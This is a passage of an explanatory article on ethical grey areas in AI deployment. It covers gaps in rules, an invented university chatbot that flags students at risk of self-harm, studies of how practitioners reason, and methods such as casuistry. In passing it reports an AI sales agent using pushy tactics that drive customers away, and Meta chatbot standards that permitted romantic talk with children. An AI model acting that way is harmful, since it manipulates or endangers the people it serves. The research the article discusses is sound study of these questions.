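# Ethical grey areas in AI deployment: how practitioners decide when no rule clearly applies

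## What makes an AI deployment decision a grey area?

Deployment is when an organisation starts using an AI system on real people or real tasks, whether in a public launch, a limited trial or the developer's own internal work. Laws, company policies and professional codes settle many deployment decisions. A grey area is a decision they do not settle, because the rules do not cover it, are vague, conflict with each other, or permit something that still seems wrong. A decision is not grey merely because the person making it has not read the rule or dislikes it.

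A practitioner is anyone whose job includes designing, approving, selling, buying or running an AI system. Researchers often use a narrower definition. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of people who work on AI in industry, and excluded studies that looked solely at public-sector developers or academic researchers. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), which interviewed people who work with agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), gave developing, selling and marketing as examples of such work. The wider definition also includes buyers, such as a university administrator who licenses a chatbot and then has to decide what it may do with students' messages, even though she may know less about the system than its developer does.

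### Four gaps in the rules

*Appraisal of What Constitutes Legal Gaps and How They Are Filled* (Ogwezzy, 2014) lists four kinds of legal gap: the law lacks a rule where it should have one, its rules are unclear, they contradict one another, or they contradict the moral order. The list concerns judges and statutes, but all four gaps also occur in the policies and codes that govern AI.

Moor (1985), in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, called the missing rule a "policy vacuum". Computers can take on any activity that can be described as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them, so they keep giving people new things to do, often with no adequate policy. Moor thought there was often an underlying "conceptual vacuum" too. In his example, people who wanted a policy for protecting computer programs first had to decide whether a program was an expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally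 protects, a process, which patents protect, or an idea that nobody owns. Chatbots raised both problems in 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" to protect what people tell chatbots, as VentureBeat reported in *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Doctors and lawyers owe confidentiality as members of a profession, but a chatbot belongs to no profession, so someone first has to decide whether confiding in a chatbot is more like seeing a doctor or keeping a diary.

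A rule can also exist but be too vague to settle the case. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car. Whether it covers a bicycle or roller skates is unclear, and rules of interpretation cannot fully remove the doubt, since they too consist of general words that need interpreting. Hart traced the problem to two handicaps of every rule-maker. The first is ignorance of fact, since nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. This leads to the second, indeterminacy of aim. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet in the park was worth excluding cars and buses, but not whether it was worth more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because the toy car had not occurred to them. Whoever applies the rule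 to the toy car has to choose between those interests, and so makes the rule's aim more definite.

Suppose a company forbids its customer chatbot to give medical advice. The rule clearly forbids recommending a dose and clearly allows giving a clinic's opening hours. It is less clear whether the chatbot may tell a user who describes chest pain to call an ambulance. The people who wrote the policy were thinking of bad prescriptions and never weighed that worry against the danger of a heart attack. They could have removed the doubt by defining medical advice more strictly, for example as any statement about a symptom, but Hart objects that such definitions settle questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

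Two clear rules can conflict. In 2025, during OpenAI's litigation with The New York Times, a court ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this "fundamentally conflicts" with its privacy commitments (quoted in VentureBeat). Its duties under the order ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). A court order outranks a company's promise, so OpenAI had little choice about keeping the chats. The grey area was in the decisions the order left to the company, such as how prominently to warn users who were about to delete a chat.

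Sometimes the rules are clear and consistent but permit something that seems wrong. Meta's internal standards for its chatbots treated romantic or sensual conversation with a child as acceptable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to a Reuters review that Global News carried in August 2025. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and called their inclusion an error, as US senator Edward Markey noted in his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*.

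The legal philosopher Lon Fuller described the reverse of this problem in a 1958 exchange with Hart, which *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) examines. In his example, a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The wording of the ban covers the truck, but its purpose may not. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies, even in a seemingly plain case, without asking what the rule is for. An engineer who agrees with Fuller could have objected that the wording of Meta's standard conflicted with its purpose, which was to control content risks. An engineer who goes by the wording would have needed a reason from outside the rules to object.

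Which kind of gap a case falls into depends partly on how the reader interprets the rule. Poggi (2022), in *Lacune e interpretazione giuridica in Normative systems*, criticises the legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin for overlooking how far interpretation determines where the gaps are. If the company reads "medical advice" narrowly, it has no rule about emergencies, but if it reads the phrase loosely, it has a vague one. This matters in practice because someone has to write a missing rule, whereas a vague rule may only need a decision about how it applies.

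### The student-support case

An invented case combines several of these gaps. A university with 20,000 students runs a support chatbot that answers questions about timetables and fees, but some students also tell it about personal problems. The supplier offers a feature that scans messages for signs of self-harm and gives the university's counsellors the names of students who seem at risk. The university can flag every student who seems at risk, only those who have opted in, or no one. Its lawyers have advised that all three options are lawful.

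The university's rules do not settle whether to turn the feature on. Staff who learn that a student is in danger must tell the counsellors, but it is unclear whether staff "learn" anything when software scores a message. If they do, the duty to report conflicts with the university's promise, on the chatbot's opening screen, that conversations are private. The law permits the university to leave the feature off, but some staff would still think it wrong to have a way of finding suicidal students and not use it.

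Suppose that every student uses the chatbot and that 100 of them are at acute risk. The feature detects 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 19,900. If the university flags everyone, the arithmetic runs:

- correct flags: 0.80 × 100 = 80
- wrong flags: 0.05 × 19,900 = 995
- share of flags that are correct: 80 ÷ (80 + 995) ≈ 7.4%

About 7% of flags are correct, and the tool misses 20 students at acute risk. The percentage is low because only one student in 200 is at acute risk (the base rate), so even a small error rate among the other 199 produces more wrong flags than correct ones. If the supplier cut the rate of false alarms to 1% and the tool still detected 80% of those at risk, 199 flags, or 71% of the total, would still be wrong. A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a student is at acute risk from 0.5% to 7.4%, roughly fifteenfold.

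The results of the opt-in depend on who opts in. The table is based on the assumption that 40% of students opt in and that at-risk students are as willing to as the rest.

| Option | Correct flags | At-risk students missed | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 80 | 20 | 995 |
| Flag only those who opt in | 32 | 68 | 398 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If students at acute risk are only half as likely to opt in as other students, correct flags fall to 16 while wrong ones stay at 398.

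### What the numbers leave open

A real university would not know these figures in advance. It would face factual uncertainty, meaning it would not know what a system will do or what will follow from its use. Students might stop confiding in the chatbot once they heard about the flags, and a counsellor's call might or might not help the student who gets it. Research can reduce this uncertainty and is worth doing because, as Moor observed, a surprising number of ethical disputes depend on facts. But research cannot remove vagueness. Legal theorists distinguish gaps of knowledge from gaps of recognition, as *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) analyses. If the university doesn't know whether a student wrote a message herself or pasted in a song lyric, it has a gap of knowledge. A gap of recognition can remain even when every fact is known, for example when it is unclear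 whether a bleak joke counts as a "sign of self-harm". Facts alone also cannot settle how much factual uncertainty is tolerable. Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, argues that such uncertainties need a moral evaluation of their own.

Even if the university knew every relevant fact, including the figures above, the effect on students' trust and the effect of every call, those facts would not settle its decision. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, collects rival tests for when it is acceptable to expose people to a risk, and they give different answers in this case.

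One test weighs total benefits against total harms. With 995 wrong flags to 80 correct ones, flagging everyone passes if one correct flag does more good than about twelve wrong flags do harm. That is easy to believe if a wrong flag leads to an awkward email, but much less so if it sends a security guard to a student's bedroom door. If the students who opt in resemble the rest, the opt-in never comes first on this test, because flagging everyone is better when flags do more good than harm and flagging no one is better when they do more harm.

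A second test requires voluntary and informed consent, which flagging everyone fails regardless of the figures. The opt-in passes but misses 68 students. Under a third test, exposure to risk must be part of an equitable system that benefits the person exposed. Flagging everyone might pass, unless the students wrongly flagged were mostly from one group, such as those writing in a second language.

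A head of student services who does not know which of these tests is right faces moral uncertainty, which more data about the chatbot will not resolve. Van de Poel uses the COVID-19 lockdowns to show how this differs from factual uncertainty. Governments did not know how well lockdowns would work, and they also did not know how to weigh health against liberty. Philosophers have built formal theories for making choices under moral uncertainty, but they disagree about which is right.

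Disagreement is a different problem from uncertainty, because people can disagree even when each of them is sure. The head of counselling may be sure that saving lives comes first, while the students' union is equally sure that nobody should scan private messages. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes disagreements by how they could be resolved. Two people who disagree about whether the cinema is open can look for evidence, and a couple who want different holidays can look for a compromise. But when two people disagree about whether they are morally obliged to give their holiday money to charity, it is not obvious whether they should treat each other's views as evidence, split the difference, or apply a moral principle regardless. A meeting about the chatbot could easily involve all three kinds of disagreement, and the people there could not tell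 from a vote which ones they had resolved.

Even one person with all the facts and a settled moral view may hold values that can't be measured on one scale. She may care about students' lives and their privacy, but have no way to say how much loss of privacy saving a life would justify. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, discuss a content-moderation program that must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. The reasons to remove it are to protect children and the dignity of the woman pictured, who is still alive, and the reason to keep it is to preserve history. In one version of the example, removal scores 3 moral points and leaving the picture up scores 4. The whole difficulty lies in assigning those scores. The threshold of twelve wrong flags has the same weakness,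 since it assumes that someone can measure an unwanted intrusion and a life in the same units. Baum and Slavkovik argue that collecting people's opinions only moves this problem elsewhere, so the university would still have to weigh these values if it surveyed students.

### How a technology can undo a norm

Custom would normally guide people where no rule applies. They have a fair idea of what a friend should do on hearing a threat of suicide, and of when a counsellor may break a confidence. *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty* (Nickel, 2020) explains how a new technology can undo this guidance. It starts from Robert Baker's idea of moral disruption, in which an innovation undermines an established moral norm and no new norm clearly takes its place.

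Baker's example is the mechanical ventilator, which by the 1960s could keep some people with severe brain injuries alive indefinitely. Physicians had sworn to do everything in their power for the sick, which they understood as a duty to preserve life. For a patient with little or no brain function, the oath no longer gave clear guidance. Neither doctors nor families knew whether switching off the machine meant killing the patient or letting the patient die, and the question mattered more because the patient's organs might be transplanted.

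Nickel asks whether such uncertainty is itself a harm. On what he calls the Harm Account it always is, because people who do not know their own obligations cannot properly exercise moral agency or tell what to expect of others. He raises two objections. First, it seems odd to count the loosening of the old norms as damage when most people now accept withdrawing ventilation with the family's permission, and transplants have saved many lives. Second, uncertainty can be a mark of careful deliberation. A Qualified Harm Account therefore exempts uncertainty that is part of moral progress or reflects careful deliberation. Its weakness is that while people are living through a change, there may be no fact yet about whether it is for the best, since the same technology can develop in many ways.

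Nickel does not choose between the accounts, but finds that both support taking steps to prevent, reduce or compensate for the disruption. He warns that people convinced a change is for the best tend to discount everyone else's uncertainty. A supplier who is sure that its self-harm detector is progress would be prone to this.

The student-support case fits the pattern well. A student who tells the software that she wants to die may not know whether this counts as telling someone, and the staff do not know whether it counts as telling them. The norms for friends and for counsellors both assume a human listener, and no accepted norm yet covers software that reads every message and could raise the alarm. Nickel expects this kind of uncertainty to appear more often as public controversy than as puzzlement, because some people escape it by clinging to the old norm and others by rushing to a new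 one.

Baker's remedy was for a profession to set norms early. In his history, bioethics arose because the American Medical Association failed to do this for ventilators and kidney dialysis, and outsiders took over. Nickel answers that many disruptive technologies have no authoritative and trusted profession that can act. University administrators who buy chatbots are not such a profession, so the choice between the three options falls to whichever staff are responsible for the contract.

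## How do practitioners decide when no rule applies?

Researchers know more about people who build AI systems than about people who buy them, such as the university staff who must choose between the three chatbot options. The widest survey of the evidence, an August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, lists procurement staff among the roles that researchers have neglected. Deng and colleagues searched databases in computer science and other fields, followed up citations, and found 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Only nine of these studies included participants from Asia.

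Most of the researchers relied on what people told them. They used interviews in 106 of the studies, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26, with some overlap. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks about it, and two ran controlled experiments. Practitioners can explain their decisions in an interview, but they may remember them as more careful than they were. Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell whether different rules or training would have changed a decision. Most of the studies also concern predictive machine learning rather than generative AI, so their findings may not fully apply to chatbots.

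### More awareness, but low priority

Between 2019 and 2022, many developers told researchers that they had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work. Those who tested their systems for bias often did so because of a public scandal or one motivated colleague. Since 2023, more practitioners have described regular fairness tests, standard documentation and specialist jobs.

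Some of this change might only reflect whom the researchers interviewed. In *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) interviewed 55 AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023 about how they dealt with mixed moral feelings about their work. Deng and colleagues also cite a comparison in which Vaast questioned the same 26 practitioners in both years. These 26 also thought that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important, whether or not they had much experience of it themselves.

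The new specialist jobs may not help much in grey areas. Donig reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that positions such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical jobs in compliance multiplied. This doesn't necessarily mean that ethicists and auditors lost jobs, since other kinds of job may have grown faster, but a compliance specialist's main skill is applying existing rules.

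More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development, though that count doesn't measure how often the lower priority changes a decision. Bias checks usually have to fit product teams' timetables, so they stay superficial. Managers tend to resist concerns that would cost money or delay a launch, and startups have even less time and money to spare. Griffin (2024), in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, adds that developers have few occasions to reflect on or discuss ethical questions, and that their incentives favour profit and prestige.

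Under this pressure, people can treat the lack of a clear rule as permission. Findlay and Seah (2020), in *An Ecosystem Approach to Ethical AI and Data Use*, quote a workshop participant who said of contract work that "as long as nothing is flagrant you do what needs to get done". Practitioners who want more time to address a concern often warn their managers about regulation, an argument that Deng and colleagues describe as powerful. Even a pending law can move a company to act. But the argument is weaker in a case like the university's, where the lawyers have already said every option is lawful.

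### Three ways of reasoning

For *From Values to Frameworks*, Theodore Roberts and Bahram Zarrin interviewed 11 practitioners for 30 minutes each to learn how they reason when values conflict. In an earlier survey, Jakesch and colleagues had asked AI practitioners, crowdworkers and a sample of the US public about twelve values, including fairness, privacy, safety and performance. Practitioners gave more weight to fairness, and the public to safety and privacy, but the multiple-choice answers did not show why. Roberts and Zarrin asked their interviewees to explain every answer.

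They used three invented scenarios, split into ten questions, and added complications as each scenario went on:

- **Sales.** A company tells an AI agent to make as many sales as possible, and it uses pushy but legal tactics. Complaints soar and customers leave. It then emerges that the agent's tactics resemble those of the more effective human sellers. Participants had to say whether customers should be able to turn the pushiness up or down, and whether an agent should meet a higher standard than a person.
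- **Scheduling.** An agent that assigns jobs to field workers gives some of them more work than others.
- **Purchasing.** An agent starts to favour suppliers with lower emissions, which raises a client's costs without the client knowing why. Participants answered first in their own jobs, then as an executive who sets the default, and finally as a "global citizen".

Most people rarely argued from the twelve values, although Roberts and Zarrin had expected them to. Many talked about the law, company policy or business practice instead. The researchers sorted the answers into three patterns.

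Customer-centred reasoners see AI as a tool. They think the supplier must make it lawful and trustworthy, and the customer is responsible for how it is used. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" Design-centred reasoners look for safeguards to build in, such as monitoring, feedback or a human who makes the final decision. Ethics-centred reasoners, such as the product manager who said "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," ask what is right beyond what law and policy require.

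The scheduling scenario shows how these patterns can lead to different decisions. The agent assigns jobs by past performance, distance and availability. This may entrench the advantage of some workers, because those who get few jobs have little chance to improve their record. An engineer could correct this, but doing so would make the schedule less efficient. The interviewer then adds three facts, one at a time. Customers are using the agent's recommendations to help set bonuses and performance ratings, and workers can lose their jobs as a result. The agent gives more work to people who accept irregular hours and overtime, and so favours men, younger workers and people without children. Some of the workers who lost out go to the press. Roberts and Zarrin designed the scenarios so that nobody needed legal knowledge to answer, although a real employer would have to think about discrimination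 law.

The quotations are rarely matched to questions, so these answers are reconstructed from the definitions. A customer-centred product manager would probably keep the efficient schedule, explain to customers how it works, and offer them a setting that spreads jobs more evenly. The link to bonuses might not change her mind, since customers decide how to pay their own staff, but the press coverage might, because it could damage her customers' business and her own.

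A design-centred engineer would want to act earlier, when tests first suggested that the preference could reinforce itself. He would add a check for this, monitor how jobs were distributed among groups, and require a manager to review any rating that relied on the agent.

An ethics-centred scientist would correct the algorithm even if the schedule became less efficient and no customer had asked for the change. One applied scientist in the study said that a correlation with gender, parental status or age "shows that it is unfair". All three people could agree to add a setting for fairer schedules, but the product manager would let customers switch it off.

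Most participants favoured one pattern throughout. One product manager gave ethics-centred answers to eight of the ten questions. Another, usually customer-centred, made an ethical argument about the sales agent, but only because it also served the long-term interests of customers and the company. Technical staff often used design-centred reasoning, while product and project staff were split between ethics-centred and customer-centred reasoning. Roberts and Zarrin conclude that an organisation should make sure its decisions draw on all three patterns. This could plausibly reveal blind spots, but they did not test whether mixed teams make better decisions.

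Eleven people are too few to establish that someone's job shapes how they reason. They had about three minutes for each of the ten questions, and their answers had no consequences for them. The paper acknowledges that sorting the answers was partly a matter of judgement. It quotes one engineering manager as an example of design-centred reasoning, but later describes the same person as consistently customer-focused. The three patterns are therefore more useful as a list of considerations to look for in a discussion than as personality types.

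### Decisions in everyday work

For *Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 23 AI practitioners and drew on observations of one who worked in an industry laboratory. The practitioners said they relied on rules of thumb, intuition and creative problem-solving to get through work that was often ambiguous. Bennett argues that approaches to governing AI often assume a predictable process that ends in a fixed product, and that people should treat ambiguity as a normal part of the work and an occasion for ethical reflection, rather than as a failure.

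In the student-support case, someone who prepares examples for the self-harm detector has to decide whether a bleak joke is a warning sign. She may decide by intuition, in seconds, and the detector may then classify what thousands of students write in a similar way. Intuition may be unavoidable, but if she doesn't record her reasons, the university cannot review them when it decides whether to turn the feature on.

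Commercial pressure is one explanation for why ethical concerns go unaddressed. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) looked for others by studying a field whose members share a moral purpose. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems for combating human trafficking. They found that a concern can be lost at four stages: noticing a problem, weighing it, acting on it, and building the answer into a system.

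Some people did not notice a problem, or had no words for it. One interviewee, who searched for signs of trafficking in visa, travel and financial records, could think of little to say when asked whether this might lead to racial profiling. Others saw the same problem but weighed it differently from one another. An investigator who worked on the dark web called protecting data at all costs "kind of a hindrance to the cause". Someone who built tools for police and border agencies thought human rights justified limits on identifying individuals, even though investigators would learn less.

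Practitioners could not always act on their judgements. One researcher developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with the people who would use it or be affected by it. The fellowship funding the work provided neither the money nor the contacts to do this, and the researcher lost motivation. Even finished tools sometimes fell out of use when staff left.

In a project that closely resembles the university's, an organisation built a chatbot for people who might be victims of trafficking. Its developers assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so they left out user accounts, did not collect IP addresses, reset conversations after two hours of inactivity, and added a quick-exit button. They also debated at length whether the chatbot should connect users with a human advocate, because of the risks to consent and privacy. The university's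 chatbot could similarly offer to connect a student with a counsellor instead of sending students' names to counsellors. This would protect the student's choice, but it would not help students who declined.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify three conditions that helped people act on their concerns: time and money, experience of more than one professional setting, and a mandate that would outlast a single project. For example, a researcher at an international organisation could refuse to share victims' data with the police because the unit's job was to protect victims. Reflective people may be more likely to seek out experience of several settings, so that experience may not be what made them reflective. The study relies on interviewees' own accounts and does not include trafficking survivors.

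### Passing responsibility on

Practitioners can also leave a doubtful case to someone else. *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (Orr and Davis, 2020) found that this was common among 21 practitioners in Australia, drawn equally from companies, the public sector and universities.

Many practitioners looked first to the law, their employer or their client. One in the public sector asked whether something was legal before asking whether it was ethical, and found the second question "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Another relied on the company's motto but could not remember what all its letters stood for. A third said their firm would give advice and refuse to do anything illegal, but "ultimately, it's up to the client". Once a product was in use, practitioners also assigned responsibility to its users and to the system itself, and one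 compared the work to making guns for the army.

Practitioners accepted some responsibility because clients rarely understood the technical choices. An academic said there was always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Working out how can also involve moral choices. If executives ask only for higher profits, a data scientist may have to choose a target that software can measure, such as clicks, and may end up promoting content the executives would never have approved. The executives can change the goal but may not understand the model, and the data scientist who does understand it has little say.

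Long supply chains make these decisions harder. Deng and colleagues cite research by Cobbe and colleagues on an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company cannot see how others made or used the parts of a system. For example, a company may want to check its model for bias but need data that belongs to another company using the model.

Leaving a decision to someone else can be reasonable. The university knows its students better than the chatbot's supplier does, and has responsibilities towards them that the supplier lacks. But whoever is left to decide needs enough information and freedom to do so. Do-Ngoc and Carmel object to developers who leave the ethics to users or the courts, because earlier technical choices affect what those people can know and do.

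In the student-support case, the supplier may have set the detector's sensitivity, and so how many students it wrongly flags. The supplier might leave the ethics to the university, whose managers might rely on their lawyers' advice, while the counsellors assume the managers have thought it through. Everyone would then have a reason to believe someone else had dealt with the question, although nobody had decided whether 995 wrong flags were acceptable.

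### The power to object

Practitioners who notice a gap in the rules may find it risky to say so. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that people who raise ethics issues in technology companies take on great personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds. Frequent reorganisations also make it hard for them to maintain the working relationships they depend on.

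How people express a concern can affect whether others take it seriously. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 technologists, including researchers, developers and activists, and found that some ethics practices gained legitimacy by drawing on the authority of automation and numbers. At the university, an analyst who presents a false-alarm rate might therefore be taken more seriously than a counsellor who says that students will feel spied on, even though the decision depends on both. Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite other research by Widder and colleagues indicating that some members of a team have more permission to criticise than others.

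Employees may have more power when they object together. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against the company's work on AI for military drones, and the project stopped. Orr and Davis treat this as an exception because ethical decisions are rarely so straightforward and companies are rarely so responsive. The employees also agreed that the work was wrong, whereas in many grey areas colleagues disagree about whether the work is wrong.

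### What practitioners do when nobody asks

When researchers interview practitioners about ethics, they raise the subject themselves. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead observed ordinary work. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance team had provided templates, training and coaching on responsible AI.

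Responsible AI came up only once in the project meetings, and only in passing. One data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. When Nahar and colleagues asked another data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect that news stories about race and gender bias had led staff to overlook other harms, such as threats to privacy and safety.

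These data scientists had not looked for a dilemma, let alone weighed one. This makes the growing awareness in the interview studies less reassuring, because someone can agree that fairness matters and still see no question of fairness in her own project. People who volunteer for research on ethics may also care more about ethics than their colleagues do. However, Nahar and colleagues observed only one organisation, had to rely on written notes, and may have missed conversations outside the meetings.

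Practitioners can also use a tool without thinking carefully. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, who reported that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the results they chose to argue that a model was fair.

Nahar and colleagues then tested a way to make people look harder for harms. They recruited 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular commitment to responsible AI, and used a language model to write stories about severe and surprising harms that each person's own system might cause. In one example, maintenance software delays repairs to a lift because only one disabled employee uses it, and he is trapped inside for hours. Participants who read these stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read more ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories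 of harm. The experiment measured what people noticed during a study session, not whether they later built or released anything differently.

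## How can principles and past cases guide a decision that no rule covers?

A practitioner who has noticed a possible harm still has to decide what to do about it. Philosophers offer three main methods. Specification and balancing means making general principles more precise and weighing them where they conflict. Casuistry means comparing an unclear case with clear ones. Reflective equilibrium means adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

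### Specifying and balancing principles

The best-known version of this method comes from medicine. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979, starts from four principles: respect people's autonomy, avoid harming them, do them good, and share benefits and burdens fairly. Each principle must be followed unless it conflicts with another, and none always takes priority.

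Principles this general rarely decide a case, so practitioners have to specify them by adding who must do what, to whom, when and by what means. At the university, "respect students' autonomy" might become "do not pass a student's messages to other staff without her consent". Staff may find this too strict and add "unless she has said that she plans to kill herself tonight". They need a reason for this exception other than that it gives the answer they wanted. They might argue that respecting a student's autonomy includes protecting her ability to make later choices, which her death in a passing crisis would end.

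Specified principles can still conflict, and then someone has to weigh them. Beauchamp and Childress set conditions to keep that weighing from becoming arbitrary. Anyone who overrides a principle must have a better reason for following the competing one and a realistic chance of achieving its aim, and there must be no morally preferable alternative. They must also infringe the principle as little as possible, limit the bad effects, and treat everyone affected impartially.

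Flagging every student may fail these conditions even if saving lives matters more than privacy. Nobody knows yet whether a counsellor's call would help. A better alternative might be for the chatbot to first offer to connect the student with a counsellor. If the university sends names to its counsellors, it could at least leave out the transcripts.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, propose a process for turning broad norms into requirements that engineers can check. Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of 40,079 configuration files for AI coding agents. These statements mostly concerned developers and others involved in the project, whereas public ethics frameworks aim to protect users and society. Gao and Banyongrakkul did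 not study whether the agents behaved any better.

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt doubts that the method can move so easily from medicine to AI. *An Inquirer's Guide to Ethics in AI*, by Silk and MacDonald, summarises the argument of his 2019 paper *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a special duty of loyalty. AI developers mostly work for companies that want to raise profits or cut costs, and owe the public no such duty. Medicine also has licensing boards, review committees and other institutions that have tested its principles on difficult cases over many years. Without such institutions, people can all endorse "fairness" while meaning incompatible things by it.

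This is a strong objection to anyone who expects to deduce decisions from principles. Beauchamp and Childress don't, but their method relies heavily on the judgement of whoever specifies the principles. The university could specify "avoid harm" as missing fewer students at risk, which favours flagging everyone, or as wrongly flagging fewer students, which favours flagging no one. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) found a similar problem in US Department of Defense guidance, which did not explain how to resolve conflicts between principles and so left complex ethical judgements to practitioners who might lack the expertise to make them.

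The university is better placed to specify the principles than the developers Mittelstadt describes, because its staff can draw on the counsellors' professional standards and existing duties to students.

### Reasoning from clear cases

People can agree about a case while disagreeing about why. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin noticed this when he worked with a body that reviewed the ethics of biomedical research. According to Silk and MacDonald, he recalled in a 1981 paper that members often agreed on a recommendation, sometimes unanimously, but not on the principle behind it. Problems with seemingly obvious solutions became harder to resolve once the members debated principles. Toulmin and the ethicist Albert Jonsen later defended casuistry as an alternative in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). A casuist works roughly as follows:

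1. Describe the circumstances of the unclear case in detail.
2. Find similar cases with clear answers, including some where the action is right and some where it is wrong.
3. List the likenesses and differences, and ask whether each difference would change the answer in a clear case.
4. Decide which clear cases the new one most resembles in the respects that matter, and say how sure the conclusion is.

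A counsellor's duty to warn is one comparison for the student-support case. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. A suicidal student, however, endangers herself, and in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978) a Californian appeal court declined to extend the duty to warning a suicidal patient's parents. But counsellors may usually break a confidence to prevent a suicide, and they normally explain this exception before a student confides in them.

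In a second case, a lecturer reads a student's despairing essay or sees her crying after class. Few people would say he had invaded her privacy, and most would expect him to ask how she is and tell her where to find help. In a third case, IT staff secretly search students' private messages for signs of distress. Most people would think this wrong, despite its good purpose.

| Case | How staff learn of the danger | Does the student know that others may find out? | What happens first |
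|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor | The student tells her | Yes | They talk |
| Lecturer | He happens to notice | Partly | They talk |
| Covert monitoring | Staff search private messages | No | Staff decide without her |
| Flagging everyone | Software scores every message | No, the opening screen promises privacy | Counsellors get her name |
| Opt-in | Software scores volunteers' messages | Yes | Counsellors get her name |

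The promise of privacy matters a great deal. If a counsellor promised complete secrecy and then reported what a student said, the student could reasonably feel betrayed, even if the report saved her life. Announcing the monitoring would remove the deception, but IT staff who openly searched everyone's private messages would still be intruding on thousands of students who had given no cause for concern.

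The strength of the evidence matters because of what staff do with it. If the lecturer is wrong about the student but starts by asking how she is, his mistake does her little harm. A counsellor can ask questions before she decides whether to break a confidence. The detector's flags are right about 7% of the time, and it sends a name to the counsellors before anyone has spoken to the student.

The objection is to the search itself more than to the use of software. Most students would object at least as much if the university hired clerks to read every message, though automation does make the search cheap enough to carry out.

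A casuist would therefore reject flagging everyone while the opening screen promises privacy, because this is too close to covert monitoring. The opt-in resembles the case of the counsellor who explains the limits of confidentiality in advance, so it is acceptable if students understand what they are agreeing to. For students who do not opt in, the chatbot could offer help directly, as the lecturer does.

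But a lecturer who read an explicit message such as "I'm going to kill myself tonight" in an essay and did nothing would be seriously at fault. The university should therefore arrange for a person to respond to such messages, even from students who have not opted in, and tell students this on the opening screen. The supplier's three options did not include this combination. The conclusion is fairly secure for an explicit plan, but much less so for a vague message.

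One objection to reasoning from past cases is that people can pick the analogy that suits them. The supplier would cite the case of the caring lecturer, while the students' union would cite the secret search. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces casuistry to theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries, and notes that modern scholars rejected it as open to manipulation. In the 1650s, Blaise Pascal mocked Jesuit casuists for finding excuses for almost any sin.

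A partial remedy is to make everyone compare the case with clear examples on both sides and apply each distinction consistently. A supplier who uses the lecturer as an analogy must also accept that the lecturer speaks to the student before telling anyone else. This makes a convenient analogy harder to defend. Someone still has to choose the examples, so it helps if the supplier and the students' union can each add their own.

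### Adjusting principles and judgements together

John Rawls described reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start from their considered judgements, the ones they make when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. They look for principles that fit these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever seems less convincing, and continue until their principles and judgements agree.

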